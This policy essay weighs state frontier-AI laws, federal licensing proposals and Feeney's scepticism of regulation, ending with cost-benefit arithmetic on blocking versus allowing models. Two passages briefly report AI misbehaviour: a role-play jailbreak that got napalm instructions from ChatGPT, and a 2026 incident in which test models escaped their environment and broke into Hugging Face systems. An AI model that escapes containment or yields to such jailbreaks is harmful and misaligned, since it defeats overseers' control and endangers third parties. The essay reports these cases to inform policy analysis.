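Nearly all state deepfake laws impose liability only after someone has spread a fake (Mercatus Center, *The Deepfake Challenge*). State laws on frontier models, by contrast, give developers duties before anything has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028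 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Feeney does not appear to have commented on these three laws or on whether Congress should preempt them, so his view can only be inferred from his tests. The laws partly address catastrophic risks, which are less definite than the harms he usually wants legislators to identify, although his exception for a very high risk of death or serious injury might cover some of them. New York's revenue threshold addresses his concern about burdening small competitors. He would probably find incident reports easiest to accept, because they follow an actual event and produce evidence about real harms. Audits fit his approach less well, since companies must pay for them even when nothing has happened. But they may do the most to restrain a reckless developer, who could otherwise publish a reassuring framework and then ignore it.

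The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

Feeney's tests cover what a rule does but not which level of government should write it. He strongly defended Section 230, a federal law that overrides conflicting state rules, including AB 2655. But the deepfake law he liked best came from Virginia, and a federal statute broad enough to override SB 53 could also override laws like Virginia's unless Congress exempted them.

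## A federal AI agency and licences for AI developers

A licence would go further than the state laws on frontier models, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model or even building it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from any company that broke its safety standards. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also wanted a regulator for AI but thought Congress knew too little to design one. That June he and two colleagues introduced a bill for a 20-member commission that would first work out how AI should be regulated.

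Congress has not created a federal AI agency or required AI developers to get licences. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests, but not to get a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal" in the federal attitude to AI regulation.

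In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a 300-page draft of a federal framework. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Jennifer Huddleston (2026) welcomed Congress taking up a job that she thinks neither the states nor the White House should do. Huddleston, who works on technology policy at Cato, wants entrepreneurs to be free to use AI, with narrow rules for particular applications. Her position is close to Feeney's, but he left Cato four years before she wrote the paper.

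### What Feeney has said about catastrophe

Feeney's main work on AI after ChatGPT is *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Feeney, 2023), a report the Centre for Policy Studies published a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report challenged widely cited fears about AI at a time when people were warning that it might upend economies or even destroy civilization. Feeney looked for rules that would support safe use and reassure the public without stifling innovation. The Centre's announcement of the report, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Coupland, 2023), more bluntly called "sci-fi narratives" about AI's destructive potential "overblown", though that wording may not be Feeney's own. The announcement also presented the summit as a chance for Britain to lead on AI regulation, so the Centre was not asking for AI to go unregulated.

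Feeney does not seem to have said publicly whether the United States should create an AI agency or license developers. His scepticism about catastrophe also applies to the United States, since a model's risks are the same there as in Britain. His advice about British regulators is harder to apply, because American agencies have different powers and the First Amendment limits what they can do.

Britain has since provided an odd example of reliance on existing law. In September 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so did not need a bill. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. But copyright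 law protects authors, so a developer that paid for all its training data could go ahead however dangerous its model was. Feeney's test is whether existing law covers the harm in question, and Narayan's argument fails it.

### Section 230 and the advantage of incumbents

Feeney's most useful argument about licences comes from his defence of Section 230. The law's "shield", as he calls it, protects websites from liability for users' posts. Its "sword" lets websites remove material they find objectionable, such as beheading videos, even if it is lawful.

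Citron and Chesney thought their condition for keeping the shield, "reasonable steps", was undemanding. They suggested that it could expire unless Congress renewed it, as Congress does with a surveillance power called Section 702. Feeney already expected the largest companies to shape the standard, and he thought renewal would make this worse by giving them a new opportunity every few years to persuade lawmakers and regulators that "reasonable steps" meant whatever the companies were already doing.

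Suppose a large video platform has built a detector that scans every upload for deepfakes. It can truthfully tell Congress that scanning works, and it will pay nothing more if scanning becomes the standard. A small forum would then have to buy a detector, perhaps from the platform, or lose its protection from lawsuits over its users' posts. This could happen even if the platform didn't intend to hurt anyone.

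Feeney predicts this but gives little evidence for it. He cites the history of Section 702 to show that renewal debates produce unhelpful rhetoric, but that doesn't show that large firms write the standard. Courts could also expect less of a small forum than of Facebook, though the forum would find out how much was enough only after somebody had sued it.

The mechanism is stronger for licences in one respect, because a website without a liability shield can stay open and defend itself in court, whereas an unlicensed developer must stop. Incumbents would also be the obvious companies for a new agency to consult. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but they accept that the industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to define unacceptable risk in their own safety policies.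 An agency would probably start from those policies, and a company could easily follow a rule taken from its own policy.

Drug regulation shows how a regulator can develop close ties to the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute, which generally favours tougher rules for AI companies, cites an estimate that fees from applicant firms pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The institute thinks this arrangement gives drug companies leverage over the agency.

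The comparison with Section 230 is weak in another respect. Almost anyone can start a forum, but Anderljung and Korinek expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power alone. A company that can pay for that can probably pay for a licence application too. Anderljung and Korinek still concede that the market may become more concentrated, and would respond by subsidizing computing for smaller developers and using antitrust law.

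Which developers need a licence would depend on where the government sets the computing threshold. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the European Union chose 10^25 for its special category. If computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same, a licence meant for a few very large companies will gradually apply to smaller ones. Anderljung and Korinek would adjust the threshold over time, but each adjustment would give incumbents the kind of opportunity that Feeney feared from renewals of Section 230.

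Licensing could also hurt small firms that don't need a licence themselves. Anderljung and Korinek want developers to show "great restraint" in open-sourcing frontier models, that is, in publishing them for anyone to run and modify. A start-up that would have built its product on a free model might then have to rent one from a licensed incumbent. This seems a more realistic version of Feeney's worry than a start-up filling in licence forms. But Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a single British regulator for the underlying models could reduce the total burden of regulation. That is plausible for faults in the model itself, because one developer can fix them for all its customers, though a bank or hospital would still have to check how it used the model.

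Altman's 2023 testimony looks like a clear example of an incumbent asking for a barrier to entry. He changed his mind two years later, which suggests that large developers do not always want such barriers.

Section 230 may offer AI developers little protection. A chatbot composes its answers instead of passing on what somebody else posted, and the AI Now Institute cites legal scholars who conclude that the law will not cover it. If they are right, people harmed by a chatbot's output can at least sue its developer, and under Feeney's approach such lawsuits would do much of what others want licences to do.

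### When liability comes too late

Anderljung and Korinek agree with much of this. They say that regulation should act as close to the harm as possible where that works, and that many harmful uses of AI are already crimes, including cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens. They also liked the part of Biden's executive order that called for standards for DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, a narrow measure against a specific harm, much as Feeney would want.

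They think it is not enough, because frontier models surprise the people who make them. Researchers had used GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered that it performed better when told to think "step-by-step". Safeguards are also easy to get around. In 2023 a user obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Once a company has published a model, it cannot control what people do with it. Researchers found that they could remove the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

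A lawsuit helps when the victim can find the culprit, prove what happened and collect the money. An epidemic might leave no sign that the person who started it had used a chatbot. Even if the victims traced it to a chatbot, the developer could not compensate millions of families, and no court could recall a model that thousands of people had copied. Anderljung and Korinek add that making companies liable for reckless releases would probably take a new statute. Officials might also be unable to stop a release they knew to be dangerous, because Congress did not design the president's emergency powers or the FTC's power to act against unfair business practices for that purpose.

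They therefore suggest a "safety case" for the riskiest systems. The developer would have to present evidence that its model did not pose an unacceptable risk, and the regulator would probe that evidence and decide. Like the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer would have to show only that the risk was acceptable, not that the model was harmless, so the usual complaint that no product could pass does not apply.

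The FDA is the obvious American model for such a system, because a drug company cannot market a new medicine until the agency approves it. The AI Now Institute finds that checkpoint hard to reproduce for AI. Many companies build AI for their own use and never sell it, and a definition broad enough to include them could count Walmart as an AI company. Another obstacle is *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out the new agency's powers in advance, even though the technology may have changed by the time the agency opens. These problems lend some support to Feeney's long-standing point that a real danger does not guarantee a workable rule.

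An incident in July 2026 makes it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI was running an in-house cybersecurity test when its models got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two and a half years earlier, Anderljung and Korinek had listed exploiting software vulnerabilities and evading human control among the capabilities that could justify regulation.

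It is less clear that the incident supports a licence. The models broke out while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. A licence for development might have helped if it had set standards for secure testing, but a narrow rule on test environments could do the same. It was also easy to identify who was responsible, because OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators. LawAI contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

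Feeney could accept all of this and still oppose licences. He already allows for intervention where the risk of death or serious injury is very high, but he would doubt that an official can recognize a dangerous model. Anderljung and Korinek themselves say that a frontier model's capabilities are often hard to understand even after intensive testing, and a regulator reading a safety case would have the same trouble. The licence might then burden every developer and reassure the public about a model that nobody understood. He could instead support rules at the points where a danger becomes visible, such as screening DNA orders, or a power to halt a particular release after a bad test result.

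Feeney's argument is better than the one Juan Londono, a Cato analyst, made to the Trump administration. Londono warned that if the administration gave up its light touch now, it would probably enact harsher regulations once more powerful models arrived. That is a reason for restraint only if the harsher regulations would be mistaken, and they might not be if the models were more dangerous. Feeney's argument, which rests on regulators' ignorance, doesn't have this flaw, but it assumes that a regulator who cannot tell whether a model is safe should allow it. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

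### The cost of each mistake

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, provides a way to work this out. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, starts from the two errors a regulator can make, which are to block a harmless innovation and to allow a harmful one. He borrows a method from statistics to calculate how strong the evidence of danger must be before blocking is the cheaper choice. In simplified form, the regulator should block when

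likelihood ratio > (chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the test results would be if the model were harmful than if it were harmless. Each cost is the extra loss from making the wrong decision instead of the right one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred is dangerous, that wrongly blocking a model causes a loss of 10 units and that wrongly allowing one causes a loss of 500. The threshold on the right-hand side is then 9.9 ÷ 5, or 1.98, so the regulator should allow the model unless its test results are at least about twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If the loss from wrongly allowing a model is 10,000 units instead, the threshold falls to 0.099, and the regulator should block the model unless its results are at least about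 ten times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

The burden of proof is now on the developer instead of the regulator, although the chance of danger is still one in a hundred. If the tests provide no evidence either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the regulator should allow the model in the first case and block it in the second. A lack of evidence is therefore not in itself a reason to allow a model, and Feeney's reply works only if the possible loss is modest or very unlikely.

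Between the clear cases, Kaivanto thinks it is sensible to wait and monitor. Regulators can do this with a "sandbox", a trial of limited length and scale under their supervision. A sandbox would let firms experiment and officials learn from small mistakes, which makes it an attractive compromise for someone with Feeney's views. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of general-purpose models, not the models themselves.

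The same reasoning applies to a licensing system as a whole. If licences cost the country 10 units a year in paperwork and delayed products, and halve a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster, the expected yearly saving is 0.5 percent of the loss a disaster would cause. Licences are therefore worth their cost only if that loss is more than 2,000 units. They would save an expected 2.5 units a year if the loss were 500, and 50 if it were 10,000.

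Feeney's concerns can change the result. If licences protected incumbents so well that weaker competition raised the yearly cost from 10 units to 60, they would not be worth having even against the larger disaster. They would also not be worth having if the cost stayed at 10 units but the yearly risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, because they would then save only 5 units.

These figures also show that liability can deter too little when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a developer with assets of 500 units could halve the risk by spending 10 units a year on safety. It can never pay more than 500 in damages, so the precaution saves it at most 2.5 units a year however large the disaster, and it will not take it. That is the right decision for everyone if the disaster would cost 500, but if it would cost 10,000, the developer saves 10 units by exposing other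 people to an expected loss of 50. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but only up to the amount an insurer could pay.

The dispute over licences therefore depends largely on how likely the worst case is and how bad it would be. Anderljung and Korinek judged dangerous capabilities likely enough to justify regulation, but they gave no figure for the probability or the loss. The Centre called such fears overblown in its announcement, also without giving figures.
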